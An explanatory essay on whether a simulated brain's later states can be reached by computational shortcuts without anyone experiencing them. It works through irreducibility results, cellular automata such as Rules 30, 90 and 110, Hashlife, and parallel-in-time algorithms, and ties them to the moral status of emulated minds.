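# Speeding Up or Skipping the Simulation of a Mind: Computational Shortcuts and Moral Status

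## The question: speeding up, pausing, skipping and predicting a simulated mind

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a model of its parts and connections, and run the model on a computer. The computer would calculate the brain's state at each moment from its state the moment before. Nobody has done this for a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

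If such a model ran, and if somebody were conscious in it, whoever operated the computer would have unusual powers over that somebody's time. An operator can speed up an ordinary program, pause it, or swap it for a quicker program that gives the same answer. One argument holds that the swap is impossible for a mind:

1. The only way to get the later states of a brain-scale system is to run its steps.
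2. Running those steps at full fidelity produces the mind and its experiences.
3. So nobody can obtain the result without the experience.

If the argument is sound, anyone who wants to know exactly how a simulated person would react to terrible news has to make a person experience it. But premise 1 is about computation and premise 2 is about consciousness, and either can be false while the other is true. If a shortcut exists, meaning a method that gets a later state or output with substantially less computation than running every step, an operator might get the simulated person's state after the news without anyone experiencing it, even though a full run would have been conscious. If no shortcut exists but simulations feel nothing, the operator has to run every step, but doing so hurts nobody.

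### Where the premises come from

Premise 1 draws on the idea of computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose later states cannot be found with substantially less computation than running it. In *On the Nature of Time*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram contrasts simple systems, whose state after any number of steps can be worked out at once, with others where one presumably has to run every step. Wolfram Science's *The Phenomenon of Free Will*, a passage from his 2002 book, applies the idea to human decisions. He presents the claim about brains as a strong suspicion, without proof. The popular description of irreducibility, that "no formula" gives step n directly, has no exact meaning until someone says which operations a formula may use, as *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out.

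Even if brains are irreducible, premise 1 does not quite follow. Irreducibility means that no method can reach a given state with less computation, but a method that uses as much computation or more might reach it without passing through anything resembling a mind. Premise 1 is true only if no such method exists. The closest published claim is what the physicists Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, call computational sourcehood. This is the conjectured property of a process that any successful reproduction of its outputs must contain a near-exact image of it.

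Krumm and Müller's example is a cook, John, who chooses each morning from thousands of possible breakfasts. Scientists scan his flat, including his brain, lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and let the computer work out the next morning's choice. John makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup because he has remembered his late Canadian wife, and the computer gives the same answer. Krumm and Müller ask whether the computer had to go through something corresponding to that memory to arrive at the omelette, and the question is the same whether it finishes before or after breakfast. If it did have to, the safe held "another representation of John". They conjecture that this is true of most programs, but say they could not settle the conjecture. Their subject is free will, though, and a representation of John's grief does not by itself amount to a John who grieves.

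Getting from one to the other requires premise 2, which is usually supported by computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. *Replication Ethics* (2017) states that unless one takes a functionalist view, it does not follow that an emulation of a human brain is conscious. *Duplicating the Brain* sets out the position of critics, who hold that a conscious machine would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, not just simulate them.

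Functionalists also need to say which computation is the right one. *Is the mind a program?* lists conditions that a simplified description of a brain would have to meet before we could expect a program built on it to have the same experience. The description should be reasonably simple, contain enough of the mind's detail to determine what the experience is like, and be approximately closed, meaning that little outside the description affects what happens next inside it. These conditions all come in degrees, so premise 2 may hold firmly for a very detailed simulation and only weakly for a rough one.

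The moral questions depend on premise 2 because most writers take moral status to depend on sentience, the capacity to feel. To have moral status is to matter morally for one's own sake, so that one can be wronged or harmed. On this view, a simulation that feels nothing loses nothing if an afternoon of it is skipped. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system with a sense of justice and a conception of the good would be a person with valid claims on others, and that it could have both without sentience. If they are right, an emulated human might have a complaint about being switched off even if premise 2 is false, though not a complaint about pain. In the other direction, *Law without law* (2017) defends an unusual theory of observers on which starting a simulation does not bring anyone into existence and stopping it does not kill anyone. Both are minority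 positions. The moral claims that follow assume the more common view, so they apply if a simulated brain is conscious and mostly do not apply if it is not.

### Ada's day

Ada is a hypothetical simulated person. Her whole world, a flat with a garden, runs on the same computer as her brain, and nothing reaches her from outside. The program is deterministic and updates her state every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, so one day of her life, from midnight to midnight, takes 864 million updates.

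Each update of the simulated system's whole state is called a step. The state is everything the program keeps track of. For a brain, this might include ion concentrations, receptor densities and patterns of chemical modification on proteins, which are listed in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025). If x(n) is Ada's state after n steps and f is the update rule, then x(n+1) = f(x(n)), and her day is the sequence x(0), x(1), ..., x(864,000,000).

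The formula adapts one from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical roadmap that gave the field much of its vocabulary. The roadmap uses it to distinguish simulation from emulation. In the strict sense, a simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, whereas an emulation produces them through the same internal dynamics. An emulation's update rule therefore matches the original's once the states of one are translated into the states of the other. Ada is an emulation in this sense, but "simulated" is used here in its everyday sense, to describe anything that runs on the computer.

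The step length of 0.1 milliseconds also comes from the roadmap, and it depends on fidelity, meaning how much of the original system's detail a simulation reproduces and at what scale. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of spiking neurons needs about 1,000 steps and 10^18 arithmetic operations per simulated second. A model that also tracks the voltages and ion channels along each neuron, which is Ada's level, needs 10,000 steps and 10^22 operations. Following every molecule would take 10^15 steps and 10^43 operations. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap guessed that emulation would need a level of detail between spiking neurons and a model that includes the cell's chemistry. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists which biological details are necessary among the field's central unknowns.

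"Full fidelity" in premise 2 has to refer to a specific level of detail, and premise 1 has to be true at that same level. Simulating spiking neurons instead of ion channels cuts the computation ten-thousandfold. If a simulation of spiking neurons preserves everything that makes Ada who she is, it still runs Ada, only with less computation, and this doesn't affect the argument. Otherwise, the simpler program may behave roughly as Ada would but have a different mind or no mind at all.

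A computation can be measured by its work, the total number of operations, and by its depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. On the roadmap's figures, each of Ada's steps takes about 10^18 operations, so her day takes roughly 8.6 × 10^26. Most operations within a step can run in parallel, because each neuron's new voltage depends on the old state and not on the other new voltages. If the longest chain within a step is 1,000 operations, the whole day, run step by step, has a depth of 864 billion. At one nanosecond per operation, that takes at least 864 seconds, however many processors are used. Reducing that time requires faster components or a different method.

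### What an operator could do with the day

The speed ratio is simulated time divided by clock time, so at a ratio of 1 Ada's day takes a day. Noon falls at step 432 million and six in the evening at step 648 million, which puts 216 million steps in the afternoon. The operator has at least these options:

| What the operator does | Steps the computer works out | Order | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
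| Runs the day at a ratio of 1 | All 864 million | First to last | 24 hours |
| Runs it at a ratio of 100 | All 864 million | First to last | 14.4 minutes |
| Pauses at noon for a year | All 864 million | First to last, with a year between two of them | 24 hours plus the year |
| Jumps from noon to six | 648 million, none from the afternoon | First to last, with a gap | 18 hours plus the cost of the jump |
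| Replays a recording | None (an earlier run did them all) | As recorded, or any other | However long the machine takes to read the data |
| Predicts one fact with a cheaper model | None of Ada's | None | The cheaper model's running time |

Running faster and pausing don't change the sequence of states, because the rule f takes Ada's present state and returns the next one without using clock time. Starting from the same x(0), the computer reaches the same x(1) whether the step takes a microsecond or a century, and the same is true of every later state up to midnight. Ada's clocks and her memories of the day are part of the state, so they are the same too. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) set aside this kind of speed at the outset of *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They note that a new computer finishes a given program sooner than an old one, but they are interested in whether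 a different program could get the same result in fewer operations. Running Ada at a ratio of 100 is therefore not a shortcut, and premise 1 does not rule it out.

The result depends on Ada's world running at the same speed as she does. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a slow emulation's simulated surroundings would have to slow down by the same factor. If Ada ran at a ratio of 100 while on the telephone to someone outside the computer, each of that person's pauses would last minutes in simulated time. She would react to the silence, and the sequence of states would change.

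Philosophers have imagined much larger ratios. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, an emulation that a company tests for about 10 million subjective years in just under two years of clock time. If a single copy lived through all of it, the ratio was above five million. At that ratio, Ada's day would take about 17 milliseconds, with 20 trillionths of a second for each step. A thought experiment can assume that speed, but real hardware may well not reach it. The company also repeatedly returns Emma to earlier states and erases her memory. The computer still ran the steps that the later Emma can't remember, so they weren't skipped, and if premise 2 is true, someone lived through them.

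A jump is different because the afternoon's 216 million states never occur in the machine. The operator feeds the noon state into some other procedure and gets the six o'clock state out. Even if that state is correct to the last digit and the evening unfolds just as it would have done, Ada at six remembers an afternoon in the garden that the machine never simulated. Premise 1 denies that such a procedure could exist for a brain.

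How hard the jump is depends partly on how exact it must be. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until two runs have nothing in common. They count an emulation as successful if it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. An operator might likewise accept an evening that Ada could plausibly have had, which is easier to produce than the one her noon state leads to. But if premise 1 is about exact states, a method that produces only a plausible evening does not refute it.

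Replaying does not fit neatly into either group. The same states appear, in the same order if the operator likes, but each is read from storage rather than produced by the previous one. Zwirn and Delahaye observe that the fastest program for any single finite result is always one that prints it, and a recording of Ada's day is such a program. Replaying does not threaten premise 1, because a computer had to run the steps once to make the recording. It does cast doubt on premise 2, since one can reasonably ask whether a second showing involves a second experience.

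Predicting has the narrowest goal, since the operator may only want to know whether Ada will ring her sister that evening. A model that needs less computation might get this right without computing any of her 864 million states, much as a friend might. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. Good guesses about familiar matters are therefore weak evidence that a model has captured the person. They also aren't a counterexample to premise 1, because that premise concerns the whole state.

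But premise 1 then protects less than the conclusion suggests, because "the result" in (3) may be Ada's complete state at six o'clock or a single yes-or-no answer, and operators will often want only the answer. The difficulty comes when only a very detailed model can provide it. The essay *Nonperson Predicates* raises the worry that an artificial intelligence's models of people may themselves be people, though not necessarily the same people it is modelling. An operator who predicts Ada with a sufficiently detailed model might therefore spare her the afternoon but cause someone else to experience it.

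## What mathematical proofs say about shortcuts

According to Premise 1, a certain kind of method does not exist. Years of failed searching could not establish that, so the premise needs a proof, or at least a good reason to expect one. In a 1985 physics paper, *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram conjectured that most processes have no shortcut to their later states. He returned to the idea at length in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. The usual example of an exception is a planet circling a star. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* describes the idealised case, in which a formula predicts the outcome of a million orbits without following each one.

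Wolfram's evidence came largely from elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be on or off in eight combinations, and a rule assigns a new value to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

### Rule 90 has a shortcut and Rule 30 may not

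Under Rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Starting from a single cell, the pattern spreads by one cell per step in each direction, so running the rule for n steps takes about n² cell updates. There is a much quicker way to find any one cell. The cell at distance x from the start, where x is at most n, is on after n steps exactly when:

1. n + x is even, and
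2. wherever the binary form of (n + x)/2 has a 1, the binary form of n also has a 1.

After six steps, n is 6, or 110 in binary. For the cell two places to the right of the starting cell, (6 + 2)/2 = 4, or 100 in binary. The 1 in 100 lines up with a 1 in 110, so the cell is on. For the starting cell, (6 + 0)/2 = 3, or 011. Its last 1 lines up with a 0 in 110, so the cell is off.

The test works because a cell in Rule 90 is on when the number of routes to it from the starting cell is odd, where a route moves one place left or right at each step. These counts are the entries of Pascal's triangle, and an old result in number theory gives the digit test for which entries are odd. After a million steps, the cell 48,576 places to the right is on, because (1,000,000 + 48,576)/2 is 2^19 and a million written in binary has a 1 in the 2^19 place. The test compares 20 binary digits, whereas running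 the rule takes about a trillion updates.

Under Rule 30, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of two conditions holds now: (1) its left neighbour is on; (2) the cell itself or its right neighbour is on. In Rule 90, the second condition is only that the right neighbour is on. From a single cell, Rule 30's centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any pattern that anyone has identified. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, calls Rule 90 reducible and Rule 30 "almost certainly" irreducible. Still, each line of cells parallel to the right-hand edge of Rule 30's pattern repeats with a fixed period, so one can jump ahead along it. This doesn't help with the centre column, which moves one cell further from that edge at every step.

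In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about the centre column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether on and off are equally common in the long run, and whether anyone can compute its nth cell with less than order n effort. All three were still open in September 2026. A method that needed n^1.5 operations would not win the third prize, even though it would replace a trillion updates with a billion when n is one million, which most people would call a shortcut. A proof that the nth cell needs at least n operations would still leave open whether any method can beat the roughly n² updates of direct simulation.

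Recent results suggest that an answer is still far off. In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) proved that no column of a Rule 30 pattern grown from finitely many cells can settle permanently on one value. Such a column would need an endless alternating pattern to its left, which a finite start can't produce. He leaves open the next simplest case, a column that ends up repeating every two steps. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) includes a proof that each cell has an even chance of being on when the starting row is random, but the proof doesn't apply to the single-cell start.

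*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) has a result that bears more directly on how much computation a shortcut needs. A machine with almost no memory can carry out Rule 90's test by reading binary digits one at a time. The paper uses the first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's centre column to show that a machine that computes the column's nth cell by reading the binary digits of n, lowest first, needs at least 8,191 internal states. This rules out a test as simple as Rule 90's, but not a more elaborate one.

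### A definition, and a list of candidates

Part of the difficulty is deciding what exactly to prove. It would be too strict to require that every program pass through the process's own states. A program could compute the rows of Rule 30 with on and off swapped throughout, then swap them back at the end. It would never write down the true intermediate rows, but it wouldn't be a shortcut either. Zwirn and Delahaye build a definition that allows for this:

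1. An enumerating machine is a program that, given n, writes out the process's states in order until it reaches state n.
2. An efficient enumerating machine is one that no other enumerating machine beats by more than a constant factor.
3. A program approximates an enumerating machine if, on its way to state n, it writes a series of intermediate results, one for each earlier state. A single fixed helper program must be able to turn each result into the corresponding true state, in much less time than an average step takes.
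4. A process is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for all n, is an approximation of this kind.

They then prove that if a process is irreducible, no program can compute its states faster than an efficient enumerating machine, again up to a constant factor. By the definition of irreducibility, any program that computes the states is an approximation, so inserting the helper after each intermediate result turns it into an enumerating machine. The helper adds very little time, so the original program takes about as long as this enumerating machine, and therefore no less than an efficient one.

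The theorem shows that if every program must follow roughly the process's own path, none can be much quicker than the process. It does not establish the converse, so showing that nobody can speed up a process would not prove the claim about the path that premise 1 needs.

Definitions in this field compare how running times grow and ignore constant factors, because for any machine there is another that does the same computation in a small fraction of the steps by packing many symbols into one and handling them together. But an operator paying to simulate Ada's day would care a great deal about a factor of a thousand.

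Zwirn and Delahaye say they have no proof that any explicit example satisfies the definition. Their candidates include 2^n written in base 10, n factorial, the nth prime number, the logistic map (a simple chaotic equation), Rule 30 and Rule 110. The first looks like a mistake. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, notes that a program computing powers of 3 can skip most of the earlier ones, since 3^(2n) is 3^n × 3^n, and the same trick works for powers of 2.

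The 2013 paper revises the definition, calling a function strongly irreducible if the path is unavoidable for every n, and irreducible if it is unavoidable for infinitely many n. The weaker definition covers a process whose even-numbered results are always 1 while its odd-numbered results are hard to compute. Zwirn also has to assume that each process he considers has a fastest program, up to a constant factor. A theorem of Manuel Blum shows that some artificial problems have no such program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Zwirn still lists finding a provably irreducible function as an open problem.

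### Why no predictor can outrun every program

Mathematicians have proved that some computations have no shortcut, but their proofs concern whole collections of programs. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which states roughly that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. In one version given by Zwirn and Delahaye, some functions can be computed in about n² log² n steps but not in n².

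An imaginary program called Oracle illustrates the idea behind the proof. Oracle takes any program and any input and works out the program's yes-or-no output in half the steps the program itself would need. A second program, Contrary, takes the text of a program, uses Oracle to find what that program outputs when run on its own text, and then outputs the opposite. When Contrary runs on its own text, Oracle has to produce Contrary's output early, and Contrary then outputs the opposite, so Oracle is wrong and no such program can exist. Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine, one that can run any program, by more than a factor of about log² n.

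The physicist Seth Lloyd applied this reasoning to people in *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012). If reaching a decision is a computation, no general method can predict every decider's choice faster than the decider makes it. Lloyd thinks this helps explain why we feel free even if our decisions are deterministic.

No single predictor works for every decider, but each decider could still have a fast predictor of its own. For example, someone who always refuses dessert is easy to predict, which is consistent with what Hartmanis and Stearns proved. The decider that defeats Oracle consults Oracle about itself and then does the opposite of what Oracle predicts. Ada can't do this, because she receives nothing from outside and never learns what the operator has predicted.

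*The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard 2018) uses the same technique to argue for a stronger conclusion. It considers physical systems that contain a computer. In one, the computer's output aims a cannon that fires a particle at a sharp wedge, and the particle bounces either up into one detector or down into another. If a program could predict the outcome of every such system faster than the system itself runs, the computer could run that program on its own system and then aim the cannon to make the prediction false. Gorard concludes that at least one such system is irreducible, that generic physical systems permit irreducibility, and that nobody could simulate a computable universe like ours faster than it runs.

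At best, the argument yields only one system, built to contradict its own prediction. It doesn't settle whether the cannon has a shortcut when the computer runs an ordinary program. The construction also has a gap, because the contrary program has to contain the predictor for its own system, but which predictor that is depends on the finished system. This isn't a problem if one general recipe supplies predictors for all systems. But if each system merely has some fast predictor that nobody knows how to find, the contrary program can't be written this way. Repairing the gap gives a result close to what Hartmanis and Stearns had already shown.

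Gorard's definition also compares running times for a single fixed input, where it is hard to find a faster program than one that simply prints the answer. He then argues that because the particle's flight can take arbitrarily long, its outcome can be undecidable, meaning that no method could ever determine it. This doesn't follow, because a long flight still ends, and anyone who waits will see which detector fires.

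### Rule 110 and limits on depth

Adding processors can speed up a computation without reducing its total work. The best-known result on this kind of speedup concerns Rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods then proved in 2006 that predicting it is P-complete.

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NC is the class of problems that many processors working together can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it within the same limits as NC. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete,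 so if someone found a way to do it within those limits, every problem in P could be solved within them too, and P and NC would be the same class. Most researchers expect that they are different, but nobody has proved it.

Ada's day takes 864 million steps, which have a depth of 864 billion operations when run in order. The base-2 logarithm of 864 million is only about 30. If P and NC were the same, some method might simulate her day in thousands or millions of consecutive operations, though it could need an absurdly large number of processors.

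Even if P and NC differ, P-completeness doesn't rule out cutting the depth from n to the square root of n, or any reduction in total work. It also applies to the general problem of predicting from any starting row, so particular rows can still be easy. Under Rule 110, for example, a row with every cell off stays off forever. Model neurons can act as logic gates, so predicting arbitrary networks of them is hard in the same sense. But Ada is one network with one starting state, so this result doesn't show that Ada is hard to predict.

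### Shortcuts that are hard to see

If you start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, you get 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Each result is calculated from the one before it, so at first there seems to be no way to skip any of the squarings.

Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the repeated squaring. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024. The two factors give (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and by Euler's theorem, 2^60 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 77. Multiples of 60 in the exponent therefore don't change the remainder. Since 1024 = 17 × 60 + 4, the remainder is 2^4 = 16.

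With numbers this small the sequence soon repeats, so an observer would spot a shortcut anyway. For a 600-digit modulus made by multiplying two large primes, the cycle is normally far too long to notice. The best known way to do 864 million squarings, as many as Ada's steps, is one after another, unless you know the two primes, in which case about two thousand squarings are enough. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed using this to lock messages for a chosen length of time, since only the sender, who knows the primes, can use the shortcut. Nobody has proved that the recipient has no other faster method.

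An observer who didn't know the factors of 77 would have the same evidence for irreducibility that people have for Rule 30, but would be wrong to infer it. Nothing indicates that brains contain a secret like those factors.

Problems that experts have studied for decades can still have undiscovered shortcuts. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about n log n operations for n samples, and nobody found a faster method for more than 60 years. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the AI company OpenAI published an algorithm in November 2026 that needs only about n√(log n). A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. Enter.co's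 *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that hundreds of papers had assumed the conjecture to prove other problems hard. A computer had checked the refutation, but outside specialists had yet to examine it.

Proofs that no shortcut exists are much rarer. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) says that proving problems hard is itself hard. One possible example concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining a square grid of numbers. Both add up the same products and differ only in some plus and minus signs. A 13 × 13 grid has more than six billion of these products, yet a standard method finds the determinant in under two thousand operations. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claimed proof that the permanent has no comparable method. Software had verified Anthropic's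 proof, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying that no human mathematician had checked it.

Even if that proof is right, it doesn't support premise 1, because it only separates calculations where the computation required grows as a fixed power of their size from those where it grows faster. Simulating a brain is already in the first group, since twice as many steps take twice as much computation. Premise 1 needs a more precise result, for example that no method can reduce Ada's 8.6 × 10^26 operations to 10^20.

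### Whether size makes a brain irreducible

Having a huge number of parts doesn't by itself rule out a shortcut, which weakens the informal argument that a brain is too big for any formula to cover. A human brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, hundreds of millions of times as many, yet its pressure follows from their number, the temperature and the volume. The gas law doesn't tell us where any molecule will be, but in some large systems the exact state is also easy to calculate. If a row of a hundred trillion cells runs Rule 90 from any starting pattern, then after 2^k steps each cell is on exactly when one, and only one, of the two cells 2^k places away from it was on at the start. Rule 30, by contrast, seems hard to predict even when only a single cell is on at the start.

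The size of a system does matter for one method, which is to look up its future in a table. Any finite deterministic system has a complete table that lists each possible state with the state that follows it after, say, a day, so predicting the system takes one lookup. A system of N bits has 2^N states, so ten bits need 1,024 entries, and 300 bits need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. With just one bit for each synapse, a brain would need a number of entries that takes about 30 trillion digits to write out. Somebody would also have to fill in the table, presumably by running the system from each state. So "no shortcut exists" is strictly false for any such system unless one counts the work of preparing the answers and the storage they need.

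In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for something like a gas law in cellular automata by coarse-graining them, which means replacing a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only some large-scale quantities. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single new cell, and searched for a rule for updating the new cells. The rule had to give the same result as running the original automaton for several steps and then coarse-graining the result.

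In Rule 90, for example, if you keep every second cell and look only at every second step, the remaining cells again follow Rule 90. You can therefore ignore half the cells and still predict the rest exactly. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings even for Rule 110, which is universal, so a system can be irreducible in detail but predictable on a larger scale.

Zwirn replies that the predictable properties don't account for small-scale detail, and that some automata, including Rule 30, seem impossible to coarse-grain. Both points are fair. Irreducibility is a claim about the exact state, so predicting only part of the state answers a different question. That answer may still be the one an operator needs. For example, an operator might be able to predict the average activity in each region of Ada's brain without being able to predict anything she says. A simplified description that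 did determine her words would be far more valuable, but nobody knows whether a brain has one that also takes little compute to run.

### What would have to be proved about a brain

No one has proved that a brain, or any detailed model of one, is computationally irreducible. In *The Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a chapter of his 2002 book, Wolfram only suspects that trains of thought are.

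A proof that a simpler process has no shortcut would set only a tiny lower bound on the computation needed to simulate a person carrying out that process by hand. Suppose Ada spends her day working out the first hundred rows of Rule 30 with a pencil and squared paper. Anyone who predicts her notebook has to predict those rows, so if Rule 30 has no shortcut, neither does this part of her day. But a hundred rows take only about 10,000 cell updates, while the full simulation of her day takes 8.6 × 10^26 operations, nearly all of them for ion channels and membrane voltages. The proof would be compatible with a method that reached her midnight state with a trillionth of the computation. Any other calculation she did by hand would give a similarly small bound.

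A proof that covered the rest would have to show that nobody can condense the simulation of the ion channels and voltages themselves. Mathematicians haven't proved the equivalent for Rule 30, even though its entire rule fits in a sentence. Most of the available theorems describe how the required computation grows as n increases without limit. Ada's day has a fixed number of steps, so a thousandfold reduction in computation could be compatible with all of them.

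It still seems reasonable to conjecture that no formula like Rule 90's gives the exact state of a detailed brain model. The equations for neurons are nonlinear, many nonlinear systems are chaotic, and nobody has found such a formula. But the proofs leave almost entirely open how much computation a cleverer program could save. Some existing methods, such as the Hashlife algorithm for cellular automata, already reach some distant states without computing every step separately.

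## Algorithms that reach later states faster

On some starting patterns, the Hashlife algorithm reaches a much later state with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run every step. Gosper (1984), in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*, explained the algorithm using the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's automaton on a square grid. In Life, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are.

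### How Hashlife skips steps

Hashlife divides the grid into nested squares. A square of side 2^n consists of four squares of side 2^(n−1), and so on down to single cells. Whenever two squares hold the same pattern, even at different times, the program keeps one copy and refers to it twice. An empty grid 2^32 cells wide has about 1.8 × 10^19 cells, but the program stores it as 33 squares, one of each size.

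For each square of side 2^n, the program also stores what the middle part, half as wide, will look like 2^(n−2) steps later. It leaves out the edges because they also depend on cells outside the square. Influence in Life travels only one cell per step, so nothing from outside can reach the middle part in that time. Storing the result of a computation and looking it up when the same input recurs is called memoisation.

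In the smallest case, the square has 4 × 4 cells and the program calculates the state of the middle 2 × 2 cells one step later. Suppose the first three cells of the second row are on and the rest are off. The second and third cells of that row are middle cells. The second has two neighbours on and survives, while the third has only one and turns off. In the third row, the left middle cell has three neighbours on, so it turns on, and the right one has two, so it stays off. The result is a 2 × 2 square with its left column on. The program never has to apply Life's rule to that 4 × 4 pattern again.

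For an 8 × 8 square, the program needs the middle 4 × 4 cells two steps later:

1. It takes nine overlapping 4 × 4 squares, spaced two cells apart, and finds the result for each. Together these results form a 6 × 6 block, one step later.
2. It takes four overlapping 4 × 4 squares from this block and finds their results. Together these form the middle 4 × 4 cells, two steps later.

The program likewise uses thirteen results from 8 × 8 squares to advance a 16 × 16 square four steps. Each doubling of the side doubles the number of steps, so a square of side 2^42 advances 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion. If that square is empty, the thirteen smaller squares are identical at every level, so the program works out only about 40 results.

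Patterns with many cells on can also be highly repetitive. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes a version of Hashlife that ran the "breeder" pattern for a trillion steps in less than a second. The breeder's population grows with the square of the number of steps, and it ended with about 1.3 × 10^21 cells on. This is a real shortcut, because the computer never worked out most of the states in between. Life is universal, like Rule 110, but an algorithm can still skip enormous numbers of steps from particular starting patterns.

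Hashlife loses its speed advantage on disordered patterns. Even a random grid soon reuses results for 4 × 4 squares, because only 65,536 are possible, but almost none of its 8 × 8 squares recur, because there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possibilities. The program then has to compute nearly every larger result from scratch, as well as store it and search for matches. Gosper ran a travelling pattern that leaves debris behind it and found that the simulation's speed doubled every two or three minutes, but only after an initial explosion had settled into regular oscillation. According to Dr. Dobb's, Hashlife is slower than an ordinary program until a pattern settles.

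Brains look like poor candidates for Hashlife. *Winnerless competition in clustered balanced networks* notes that responses in the neocortex vary greatly when experimenters repeat the same stimulus. Some responses are more regular. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons in mice that were touching objects with their whiskers, and found that the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as a whole-number count can. But Hashlife needs the same voltages and ion concentrations, down to the last stored digit, not just the same number of spikes. If ten 32-bit numbers describe a neuron, it has about 10^96 possible states.

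A brain's wiring also makes this harder. In Life, the middle of a larger square stays free of outside influence for longer, but long fibres connect distant regions of a brain, so a region ten times as wide isn't protected for ten times as long. Rounding Ada's voltages would make more of her states match, but the program would then be simulating a coarser model of her.

### Correcting a whole day at once

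Other methods keep every step but work on many of them simultaneously. Gander (2015), in *50 Years of Time Parallel Time Integration*, traces the idea to a 1964 proposal by Nievergelt, who accepted that it would involve redundant computation. The version called parareal, which Lions, Maday and Turinici published in 2001, works like this:

1. Divide the period into intervals and use a cheap, inaccurate model to guess the state at the start of each.
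2. Run the accurate model on all the intervals at once, each from its guessed starting state.
3. Go through the intervals in order and correct each state. The corrected state at the end of an interval is F(old) + G(new) − G(old), where F is the accurate model, G is the cheap one, "old" is the previous guess for the start of the interval and "new" is its corrected value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the states stop changing.

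Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and halves every hour, but the cheap model multiplies it by 0.4 instead. The guesses improve as follows:

| | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 40 | 16 | 6.4 |
| One round | 50 | 24 | 11.2 |
| Two rounds | 50 | 25 | 12.4 |
| Three rounds | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

For instance, the 24 is half of 40, plus 0.4 × 50, minus 0.4 × 40. Each round makes at least one more interval exactly right, so three rounds are always enough for three intervals. But by then the method has taken at least as long as running the accurate model from start to finish. It saves time only if the guesses are good enough after far fewer rounds than there are intervals.

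The speedup can be large when the approximate model is nearly right. In 1996 Saha, Stadel and Tremaine applied a similar method to the solar system, computing the first week of the planets' motion on one processor, the second week on another, and so on. Their approximate model had each planet orbit the Sun as if the others weren't there. The planets pull on each other only weakly, so each round reduced the error by a large factor. The gains can be much smaller for other problems. Lions, Maday and Turinici calculated that 500 processors would solve a heat-flow problem eight times as fast as one processor, using about 60 times as much processor time in total.

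DEER takes the idea further by treating every step as its own interval. Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it for neural networks that process long sequences, in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*. DEER starts with a guess for every state, which can be all zeros. It then replaces the update rule with a straight-line approximation around each guessed state, and the trajectory these approximations produce becomes the next guess.

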